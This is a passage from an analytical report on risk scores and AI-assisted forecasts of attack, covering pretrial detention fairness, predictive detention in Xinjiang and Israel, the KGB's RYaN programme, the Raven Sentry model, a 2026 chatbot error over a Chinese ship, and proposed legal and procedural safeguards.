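| Of these, later offend | 20 | 80 |
| False alarm rate | 320 of 500, or 64% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
| Share of offenders missed | 20 of 500, or 4% | 80 of 200, or 40% |

In both groups, exactly 60% of the people rated at 60% are dangerous, but a harmless person in the first group is more than six times as likely to get that rating as a harmless person in the second.

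Adjusting the score can't solve this. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and the core of the argument is short. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who offend, and x the average score of those who don't. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must equal its base rate:

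b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

Suppose the average score of harmless people, x, is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of offenders, y. For a score with many levels, this is the equivalent of equal false alarm and miss rates. The equation then has to hold for two different base rates b, which is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that the score gives every offender 100% and everyone else 0%. If two groups have different base rates, any imperfect calibrated score must therefore give different average scores to their harmless members, to their offenders, or to both.

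Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if a yes-or-no flag has the same precision and miss rate in two groups, its false alarm rate in each group must be proportional to the odds, b / (1 − b). Those odds are 1 in the first group above and 0.25 in the second, so the first group's false alarm rate would be four times as high.

A court could equalize false alarm rates by using a different threshold for each group, but it would then jail some people at a risk level at which it releases others. Which kind of fairness matters more is a moral question. COMPAS also has a factual problem because it predicts arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a score calibrated to arrests can overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

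### Security detention

Unlike pretrial courts, security services that detain people based on predictions rarely publish outcomes, so the evidence on them consists mostly of leaks, officials' claims of success and the work of human rights groups.

In Xinjiang, in western China, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that connects officers to it, had specialists analyse the code, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app directs officers to investigate people for using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, seldom socialising with neighbours or having certain software on their phones. According to a leaked police bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang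 during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed another leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, and concluded that the system had flagged the vast majority of them for lawful behaviour.

The code, the bulletin and the list show that software picked out people whom officials then interned in large numbers. How the platform chose them is less certain. The known examples are simple rules, such as checking whether a phone's user is its registered owner. The claim that the platform also calculates anyone's chance of committing violence is an inference, and these documents contain no error rates.

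China's government said in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone more than two years without a terrorist attack. One would expect this if the detentions had stopped attacks, but also if nearly all the detainees were harmless. Even if 100 of the 15,683 people interned that week had been future attackers, more than 99% would not have attacked anyone.

The Israeli case is closer to forecasting. After a wave of stabbings and car attacks that began in 2015, mostly by people who belonged to no organisation, Israeli security services searched Palestinians' social media for signs that they resembled earlier attackers. Haaretz reported in 2017 that Israel had arrested about 400 people it found this way and had given the names of about 400 others to the Palestinian Authority's security forces.

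There is good evidence that Israel made such arrests, since security officials described the programme themselves. But the officials were inferring that the people arrested would have attacked. Attacks declined in 2016, but waves of violence also subside for other reasons. Some of those arrested faced charges of incitement, and a conviction for that proves only that someone wrote a post. Others went into administrative detention, which needs no trial and allows secret evidence, so they had little chance to show that the prediction was wrong. To estimate the false alarm rate, an outsider would need to know how many people the software flagged but the authorities did not arrest, and what those people did next.

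### The EU ban and its limits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble lists characteristics that should not be enough, such as nationality, number of children, debt and type of car. The ban is aimed at rules like the Xinjiang ones about electricity and front doors.

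The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Act allows systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It is unclear how this applies to a tool like the PSA, because an arrest is a fact about an alleged past crime, whereas the tool predicts a new one. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places instead of people. It also doesn't cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which include most of the systems that could lead to preemptive force.

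Britain is not bound by the Act. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, which used police and government data to look for people at greater risk of killing someone. According to Statewatch, the data covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people, some of whom had no convictions, and included markers of mental illness, addiction and self-harm. The ministry denied that the data included people without convictions, and said the project was for research only. The documents show that officials built and tested models, but they do not show that anyone was detained because of one.

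Such a model's flags would be wrong much more often than the PSA's. Suppose 100 of 500,000 people would kill someone in the next year, and the model catches half of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 5,050 people, of whom 50, or about 1%, would kill someone. A 1% risk of homicide might justify extra visits from a probation officer, but it would not justify detention.

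### How far this applies to strikes between states

The Wisconsin result about bail applies directly to strikes. A government can have an excellent forecast of an attack and still gain nothing by striking if the strike would not stop the attack. It must also consider the states that would attack only if struck. This group is probably more important in war than its equivalent is in bail, because a state can respond to a strike with military force.

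The result about base rates also applies to preemptive force. If dictatorships that are building up their armies attack more often than other states, a calibrated system will give more false alarms about the peaceful ones than about other peaceful states. Their people would bear most of the mistaken strikes, even though the forecasts were calibrated.

The New York simulation predicted large gains, but when courts in Kentucky and Wisconsin gave officials a score, the officials partly ignored it or returned to old habits. A forecasting system's record in tournaments may likewise be a poor guide to the decisions of a government that has one. Military commands could at least test this by randomising which staffs see a forecast during exercises, as Dane County did with its hearings.

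Researchers could not test forecasts in real crises the way they have tested risk scores in courts. Dane County had a few thousand cases and could wait two years for outcomes. No one assigns crises to presidents at random, so researchers cannot compare lenient and strict presidents as they did with New York judges. Defendants also have little opportunity to manipulate a score based on old convictions, whereas an army can stage an exercise to mislead a forecaster.

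Forecasts about states are in one respect easier to check than forecasts about defendants, because governments seldom strike first, while judges jail many of the people they think dangerous. If governments struck in five of 100 crises, researchers could still check the forecasts for the other 95. But the five would probably be the crises with the highest forecast risk, where accuracy matters most.

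Courts can also reverse a detention, but not a strike. If preventive detention holds many harmless people for each dangerous one even with court review, a government should want considerably better evidence before it launches a strike.

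## Three computer warnings that reached military commands

Armed forces seldom publish their warning systems' output or what commanders did about it, unlike courts, which keep records on everyone they jail or release. Three cases are public in enough detail to trace from the data to the people who acted: a Soviet search for signs of nuclear attack in the 1980s, a US model that forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, and a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship in 2026.

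### Project RYaN and its computer model

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told a KGB conference that the new US government was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He warned of a "real risk of the outbreak of war" in the secret speech, which the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published from Ukrainian KGB files. The KGB made detecting such an attack its highest priority and called the effort RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, joined the effort, and the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* dates their joint work from 1981 to 1989.

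Much of the public evidence about RYaN's computer comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The government released the top-secret report in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

According to the board, the KGB developed a computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. About 200 employees updated its 40,000 weighted data items. These reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

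The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 percent, though they would have preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45.

That number was a risk score, not a probability forecast. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack by surprise if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they used a measure of superiority to gauge the danger of an attack. If American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would have fallen from 45 to 40, even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. Events also could not show that the score was wrong, because a year of peace was consistent with any value.

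The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. The KGB reportedly sent results once a month to the Politburo, the committee that ruled the country. The board could not tell how much the results influenced the Politburo's thinking, and it found no evidence that anyone had tied the score to military plans. One partly blacked-out passage mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the released text doesn't show who made that claim or how they knew.

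### Orders to look for signs

The KGB also gave its officers abroad a long list of signs to watch for, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in a German translation in the Stasi's files. Some of the signs would alarm any government, such as crews moving nuclear bombs out of storage and loading them onto aircraft not normally on alert.

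Many others were ordinary political events, such as large numbers of official cars parked near the White House, officials working on Sundays or leaving a dinner early, cancelled speeches, former presidents arriving in Washington, and an increase in anti-Soviet propaganda. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB also wanted reports on movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

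A long list of this kind will almost always produce something to report. Suppose officers watch for 100 signs, each of which appears by chance in one fortnight out of 20. They will see an average of five signs per fortnight, and if the signs are independent, a fortnight with none will come only about once every six and a half years.

Counting the signs makes the error worse. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given fortnight is 1 in 10,000, and that late work at the Pentagon precedes 90% of attacks but also occurs in 30% of peaceful fortnights. Seeing late work triples the odds, to about 3 in 10,000. Five independent signs of the same strength would raise the chance to about 2.4%. But a single budget dispute could keep officials at their desks, fill the car parks and cancel trips, in which case the five signs together are little stronger evidence than one. An analyst who treated them as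 independent would then overstate the chance of attack by a factor of about 80.

In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report on RYaN every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. The board says the KGB had never before required stations to report when they had found nothing. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed an attack was near. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and they thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports about Western military preparations to satisfy Moscow's demands.

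Headquarters feared an attack and asked its officers for signs of one. The officers sent signs because they had been asked, and their reports gave headquarters more reason to be afraid. Each report could be accurate. An officer might have seen lights on late in a London ministry, as he reported, but his opinion that they meant nothing didn't reach Moscow.

The KGB understood some of these problems. In August 1984 one of its generals, Shapkin, visited East Berlin to explain the list. Wolf (1984), the head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*. Shapkin warned against being misled by a large number of signs, and wanted the list to include only steps that an attacker could not avoid. Since about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, a real surprise attack might produce few of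 the expected signs. So the list could cause false alarms and still miss an attack.

Shapkin also said that field officers would receive assignments based on the list instead of the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to keep stock phrases out of their reports. This was sensible, since officers who had seen the expected answers could copy them. But Wolf noted that selected officers would have to report on RYaN every month, so they were still under pressure to find something.

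### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year NATO tested a new way of sending the orders and moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

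The timing was bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Andropov, who now led the Soviet Union, was gravely ill. Soviet war plans assumed that NATO might use an exercise as cover for an attack.

On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the increased alert at US bases. According to the board, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Most other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. By 11 November the alert seemed to be over.

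American warning systems detected little of this at the time. US intelligence learned the extent of the Soviet alert two weeks after the exercise ended. In two 1984 estimates, analysts wrote that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. President Reagan found a later memo on the Soviet preparations "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, doubted that the Soviets could fear an American first strike because he knew the idea was preposterous.

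The board concluded in 1990 that the fear had been real, and that the United States may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It objected especially to the certainty of the 1984 estimates, because the analysts admitted knowing little about how Soviet leaders made decisions. It wanted analysts to present several explanations, with a rough probability for each, and to assess the danger of wrongly rejecting each one. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, ignoring a real fear of attack could have been far more dangerous than taking propaganda too seriously.

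Historians still disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. The National Security Archive (2015), which spent 12 years getting the board's report released, argues that it shows the scare was real, but acknowledges "vehement disagreements". In "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983 and that Soviet-bloc observers watched Able Archer calmly. Mark Kramer has also argued that Politburo records show no crisis over the exercise.

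Wolf's note gives Miles some support. The KGB had set up its central RYaN division only in July 1984, eight months after Able Archer, and had not settled how to organise it. Of the 300 posts it planned for RYaN, 50 were for this division. But the computer model and the fortnightly reports were older than the division. In late 1983 the KGB was apparently collecting many signs without a finished system for judging them, which seems no safer than having one.

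The limited alert is harder to interpret. The American analysts of 1984 reasoned that a government expecting a nuclear attack would have mobilised far more than some air units. The board replied that a frightened government might prepare quietly so as not to provoke the attack it feared. The evidence fits both explanations. The board could not easily judge how worried the Soviets were, and US intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war. The documents the National Security Archive published in 2018 also show fear "to varying degrees" among senior officials. Some Soviet commanders seem to have taken precautions against an attack, but it is much less certain that anyone was close to ordering one.

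The computer does not seem to have caused the alert, since the lowest score the board reports is 45, still above the danger line of 40. Human expectations and the exercise itself are more likely causes. The score may mainly have made an existing fear look like a measurement.

### Raven Sentry

By 2019 the United States was withdrawing from Afghanistan and had fewer troops and informants there to warn of insurgent attacks. A small group of American intelligence officers worked with Silicon Valley contractors on a model to make up for some of this loss, called Raven Sentry. Raven Sentry is probably the tool for predicting Taliban attacks that Erskine and Miller mention. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel who was on the team, described it in the Army War College's journal *Parameters* in 2024.

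The model used unclassified data on earlier attacks, weather and important dates, along with news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Unsurprisingly, attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30% lit and it was not raining. Insurgents also sometimes attacked the same places at the same time of year as fighters had in the 1980s war against the Soviet army.

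Raven Sentry issued warnings that an attack on a district or provincial centre was likely, each with a probability. Analysts used the warnings to decide where to look with classified satellites or intercepted communications, and a commander would hear about the danger along with anything else they had found. The published accounts present the model as a way to direct attention, not as sufficient grounds for a strike.

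By October 2020 the team judged Raven Sentry to be about 70% accurate. The Economist explained in 2024 that when the model gave its highest probabilities, 80–90%, an attack followed about 70% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of all attacks that the model predicted. Spahr thought the model performed about as well as human analysts and worked much faster.

If the model had been well calibrated, about 85% of those warnings should have come true, so it appears overconfident, but the warnings may have prevented some attacks. Suppose insurgents planned attacks at 85 of 100 places that received such a warning, and called off 15 because they saw extra guards. Then only 70% of the warnings would have come true, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. To find out, the team would have had to look separately at the warnings nobody responded to.

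The 70% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many warnings there were. If 14 of 20 came true, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The usefulness of a 70% rate also depends on how specific each warning was. If insurgents attacked a given district centre in 5% of weeks, a weekly warning that was right 70% of the time would be very useful. If they attacked somewhere in a province in 60% of months, a monthly province-wide warning with the same accuracy would add very little. Afghanistan was also already at war, and it is easier to predict that a war will continue than that a new one will start.

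Even so, Raven Sentry had an advantage over RYaN. Insurgents attacked often enough for its developers to compare warnings with outcomes and adjust the model, which nobody could do for a nuclear first strike. Spahr said the model was still improving when the withdrawal ended the project in August 2021. But he took part in the project, and outsiders can't recalculate the 70% from his account.

### The Chinese ship

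In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

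The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's story, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified intercepts from government databases and was wrong about the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

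The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional report. Commanders had learned to rely on such reports because they normally contained analysts' work that had been checked.

Suppose 95% of statements in such reports are right, but only 70% of a chatbot's unchecked answers to similar questions are. A commander who requires 90% confidence before boarding a foreign ship would reject an answer labeled as the chatbot's. If the same answer appeared in the standard format, which hides its source, the commander would assume it was 95% reliable and go ahead.

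In the aircraft experiments on automation bias, people knew that the advice came from a machine, but the commanders seem not to have known this about the warnings they received. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have done little good if they thought they were reading a colleague's work. The analyst, rather than the commanders, may have trusted the machine too much.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages of CNN's story in which two sources say that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source say that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation.

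CNN's account, which cites four anonymous sources, does not explain why the officials looked again. The reason matters more than how many minutes were left. If a rule required someone to check the source material before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though late. If the officials looked again only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next mistake might get through.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the second claim is one person's judgement of what China would have done, and a boarding might have ended with an embarrassed apology. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command did not immediately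 respond either. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their accounts do not independently confirm it.

The chatbot misidentified cargo that was already aboard the ship, so its error was not a forecast. But a forecasting system could easily have taken the report as an input. If that system had been used to estimate the chance that Iran would obtain a nuclear weapon within a year, the misidentification could have raised the estimate.

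### Comparing the cases

| | Project RYaN | Raven Sentry | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Data on national power, officers' reports of signs | Past attacks, weather, news, commercial satellite images | Cargo data, open sources, classified intercepts |
| Output | A power score and lists of signs | The probability of an attack on a place | A statement about a ship's cargo |
| First readers | KGB headquarters and the Politburo | Intelligence analysts | US military commanders |
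| Known military response | Air units on alert, though RYaN's role is disputed | Closer surveillance | Aircraft in the air, boarding team preparing |
| Way to test the output | None short of an attack | Comparison with later attacks | Inspection of the source data or the cargo |

The report on the ship's cargo was the easiest of these warnings to check, yet it brought commanders closest to using force on false information. So it is not enough for a warning to be checkable. Raven Sentry's warnings went to people whose job was to look for more evidence, and they had reason to look because a probability of 85% means the warning could be wrong. The report on the ship stated its cargo as fact, and commanders began planning an operation.

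In both RYaN and the ship case, a doubt or a warning label was lost as reports moved up the chain of command, although RYaN depended on hundreds of people and the ship case on a single analyst. Officers in London knew that the signs they reported were trivial, and the analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but their superiors were told neither fact. In RYaN, this problem did not depend on a computer, so replacing AI with human reporting would not remove it. AI may make it more common, because a chatbot can turn a guess into a polished report in seconds.

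None of the three warnings is known to have resulted from deliberate deception. The KGB misled itself, and the chatbot's mistake was apparently not caused by an enemy. But an opponent who wanted to cause a false alarm could have exploited the same weaknesses, for instance by altering a cargo manifest.

### What three cases leave out

These cases show how a warning can go wrong, but not how often. Suppose US analysts wrote 10,000 reports with AI in a year and 100 contained a serious error. Colleagues might quietly correct 80 of them, and 19 might go unnoticed or have no consequences. If the last one nearly led to a boarding and someone told a journalist, the public would learn of one error. The public could also learn of just one if 1,000 reports had contained serious errors, or if only one had.

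*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources said comparable mistakes had happened before, which makes it less likely that the ship incident was a one-off. But the sources gave no total, and even a full list of errors would not yield an error rate without the number of AI-assisted reports that were correct. Schuler adds that different parts of the US military and intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. They may therefore count different things as errors, or not count errors at all.

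Successes are just as hard to see, since an attack that a warning prevented leaves nothing to report. A government may also keep a success secret to protect its methods. Errors, too, may go unrecognized. If the boarding party had found ordinary machine parts, officials might have concluded that the crew had hidden the nuclear parts or that another ship had carried them.

The three cases also became public for different reasons. The Stasi's papers are open because East Germany collapsed, the Raven Sentry account exists because a member of the team wrote it, and the ship became known because four people talked to reporters. These cases are therefore not a fair sample of warnings. The US military could draw a fair sample by picking a few hundred AI-assisted reports at random from the same spring, including those that led to nothing, and then check each against its original sources.

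## Rules for AI forecasts about the use of force

No treaty deals specifically with AI forecasts of attack. Lawyers, engineers and political scientists have started to propose rules, but they disagree about whether a forecast should inform a decision to strike, justify one, or play no part in it.

### Four positions

The strictest position is that AI systems should not make such forecasts at all. The best argument for it is that a bad system's mistakes would be nearly impossible to discover. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, compare AI advice about war with military codes. If the enemy reads coded messages and acts on them, the code's users may eventually notice. But if a state strikes first because an AI system misread troop movements, the error is nearly impossible to prove. Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set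 of recommendations from an Australian National University project, adds the risk of "predicted permissibility", which is that a leader who gets one confident answer from a machine may think a war is more clearly justified than it is.

However, a general who misreads troop movements is just as hard to prove wrong as a machine, and a machine can at least be tested on thousands of other questions whose outcomes people will see. A ban on AI forecasts would also be hard to enforce. An officer who asks a language model to summarise the week's intercepts and "highlight any threats" is getting a forecast without a probability that anyone could later score.

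A milder rule would let AI systems warn of an attack but forbid using their forecasts to justify force. In the Australian recommendations, Benjamin Zala argues that governments should limit what they use AI-assisted nuclear warnings for, and favours tasks such as planning evasive manoeuvres and verifying arms control. Such uses can be worthwhile even with many false alarms. If moving aircraft off a threatened base costs $2 million and would save $100 million worth of aircraft in an attack, they are worth moving whenever the probability of an attack is above 2%.

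Leaders can't forget a forecast they have seen. Suppose a government would strike first if it thought the chance of an attack was at least 40%. Other evidence puts the chance at 30%, but an AI forecast raises the president's estimate to 60%. The government then strikes because of the forecast, even if it never mentions the forecast publicly. A rule against citing forecasts might only keep them out of the records that investigators would later examine.

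Most of the proposals below would let a forecast count as evidence, alongside intercepted orders or an agent's report, if the system and its users meet some conditions. Governments will probably use these systems anyway, and good conditions could catch some errors before anyone acts on them. But the most important condition, a track record of forecasting surprise attacks, may be impossible to meet because there are so few attacks. Strict conditions could therefore amount to a ban, and officials in a crisis would be tempted to waive them. Supporters of the conditions can reply that a system with no track record on attacks should get little weight when it forecasts one, though its record on troop movements may justify giving it some weight on whether troops have moved.

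Finally, withholding a more accurate forecast is arguably wrong too. Suppose analysts put the chance of attack at 50%, above the 40% threshold for using force, while an AI system with a better record puts it at 10%. An official who keeps the 10% forecast from the president may cause a needless war. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, also writing in the Australian recommendations, think AI could help leaders recognise when an adversary is acting out of fear, and use the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer as thought experiments.

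This argument depends on the forecast being more accurate, and a system that wins forecasting tournaments may do worse when an enemy is hiding an attack. The argument is most persuasive when the AI forecast is the lower one, because a government that waits can often reconsider. Even then, waiting would help an enemy who had fooled the system.

### What a careful state would have to do

Ashley Deeks, who co-wrote the 2018 article on machine learning and force, argued in 2026 that states must act in good faith and reasonably when they rely on AI in self-defence. Under this standard, a state breaks the law if its mistake is careless, but may not if the mistake is honest and objectively reasonable. Deeks calls the conclusion tentative because few states have taken a position and another reading of the UN Charter would make a state responsible for every mistaken strike.

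Much of the standard applies before a crisis, when the state has to train its system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and protect it from tampering. Deeks would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, friendly hackers who try to break into it, and trials against an opposing AI system. If governments think these additions go beyond what a reasonable state would do, she suggests a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that includes all three.

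In one of her examples, a state's armed underwater vehicles sink two foreign warships passing lawfully through its waters after mistaking them for attackers. If the state had tested the vehicles carefully, the mistake might be excusable under the ordinary standard, but probably not under the stricter one, because thorough testing should have revealed the fault. In another, an enemy corrupts the training data and the vehicles fire on a third country's cruise ship. The state's responsibility then depends largely on whether reasonable security and testing would have exposed the tampering.

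Investigators could apply this standard after a preemptive strike, which is a considerable advantage. They could read the test results and security records even if they could not learn whether the attack would have come, and Deeks would make the state prove that it had been careful. But the standard fits weapons better than forecasts, because engineers can test an underwater vehicle on thousands of passing ships and have far fewer surprise attacks on which to test a forecaster. Governments could also weaken the standard over time, since light testing might come to look reasonable if they all deployed systems after doing only that much.

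### The people around the system

Deeks contributed to the Australian project, which ran from 2022 to 2025 with funding from the country's Department of Defence. Erskine also submitted a shorter version of its recommendations to the UN Secretary-General.

Several recommendations concern who takes part in a decision. Jenny Davis wants the core decision makers to be experts in intelligence and military affairs rather than technicians, and wants a ban on automating the decision to use force. Yee-Kuang Heng recommends a "challenge function" focused on AI-assisted intelligence, so that someone is responsible for questioning the machine's output. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body with members from law, ethics, technology and civil society. Deeks wants contracts that let the military see how a company trained its model. Deeks also wants open reviews after errors, modelled on reviews of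 civilian casualties.

A challenge function might have caught the false report about the Chinese ship. Human control alone would not have been enough, since the people in charge had read the report. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, worries instead that slow procedures could weaken deterrence by making a state slower to respond. That delay matters if missiles are in the air, but much less if a government is considering a strike to preempt an attack expected next month.

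Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when humans oversaw it and international rules governed it. If the oversight existed only on paper, it could raise their trust without making the forecasts any better.

Müller and colleagues focus on integrators, the people who fit a system into an existing organisation. Integrators must understand both the developers and the users, who may know little about each other. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept using "AF" as its codeword for Midway. The Americans broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was running low, revealing what the codeword meant. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, arguing that better-trained users would have varied their codewords.

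A forecasting system could fail in a similar way. Its developers might have tested only whether it ranks borders correctly by danger, while a general mistakes its risk score for a probability. An integrator who knew how the developers and the general each understood the score could correct the mistake before a crisis. Müller and colleagues want integrators involved throughout, from the first discussions about a system to the training of its users and the plans for shutting it down in an emergency.

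In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) approach the problem as safety engineers. They imagine a system in which some models monitor sensors for unusual activity, others search intelligence reports and news, and a third group uses the results to suggest strategies. An error in one part can spread to the rest, and users may be unable to trace it. The system might also have to predict an adversary's movements on the eve of war after learning them from peacetime data.

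A less obvious problem is that data collected at different times may reach the system together. If a satellite image shows a brigade on Monday, the brigade moves on Tuesday, and a radio intercept places it elsewhere on Wednesday, the system could count it as two brigades.

Assaad and Williams recommend that trained experts review a system's safety before anyone uses it, with the power to reject it. The experts should also specify in advance which changes would require a new review. An independent regulator, perhaps drawing on nuclear safety, would check that these reviews were done properly. This would constrain a defence ministry that wanted a system quickly. But Assaad and Williams note that realistic testing may be impossible until a government makes a decision and sees the consequences, so reviewers might have to approve or reject a system without good evidence of how it would perform.

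### Six safeguards and the errors they catch

| Safeguard | Error it could catch | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published track record | Overconfidence, or forecasts no better than the base rate | Poor forecasts of attacks unlike any in the record |
| Stated range | One figure that hides disagreement between runs or models | A mistake that every run shares |
| Traceable sources | An unchecked chatbot answer, or one report counted twice | A false report from a trusted source |
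| Independent confirmation | A fault in one system or source | Deception that reaches both |
| Adversarial testing | Known ways to fool or corrupt the system | Tricks the testers did not think of |
| Expiry date | A forecast that circumstances have overtaken | A forecast that was wrong from the start |

A forecasting system's track record should include its failed predictions. The consultancy Rhombus Power claims that its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead and later estimated the start date almost to the day. A company that had also predicted ten invasions that never happened could make the same claim. Someone outside the company should therefore record every forecast before the outcome is known. If publishing the record would help an enemy fool the system, an oversight body with security clearance could hold it instead.

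Stating a forecast as a range would show leaders how much it varies between repeated runs and reference classes. If the range includes the decision threshold, the forecast does not settle whether to use force, and another day of collecting intelligence might be worth more than usual.

Tracing sources matters more when one AI system's output becomes another's input. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10%, and a report of fuel convoys multiplies the odds by six, raising the chance to 40%. If the system then treats a summary of the same report as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by six again and the forecast rises to 80%. This error can occur without anyone lying or miscalculating, but it would be obvious to anyone who could see that both items came from one report.

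Human analysts can provide independent confirmation only if they don't start from the AI forecast. A simple rule would have them write down their own estimates before seeing it. An agency could then also compare the accuracy of its analysts and the system over many questions.

A forecast's expiry date is easy to overlook because the forecast looks the same as time passes. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance of an attack within 14 days, with the same risk each day. After ten quiet days, the chance of an attack in the remaining four is about 10%, so a president who still has "30%" in mind is overestimating the danger threefold. When a forecast expires, officials should get a new one rather than make a decision. If they treat the expiry date as a deadline for action, it could encourage a strike, as deadlines appeared to do in the simulated nuclear crises.

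### What binds anyone now

Few of these safeguards are compulsory. The law of self-defence applies to every strike but sets no minimum probability, and the EU's ban on predicting individual crimes exempts military systems. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. Müller and colleagues suggest that this requirement arguably covers AI systems that advise on going to war. A government could answer that a forecast is advice and not a method of warfare. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

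The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive concerns weapons that can select and attack targets, so it hardly affects software that gives a president a forecast, such as a 60% chance of an attack.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI. He directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. The strategy also aims to give the military new models within 30 days of their public release. Developers or the military could test a model on past events in that time, but 30 days is much too short to build a record of its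 forecasts of future events.

International declarations are broader but not binding. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and calls for testing and for training users to avoid automation bias. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which would still allow a leader to use them because of an AI forecast.

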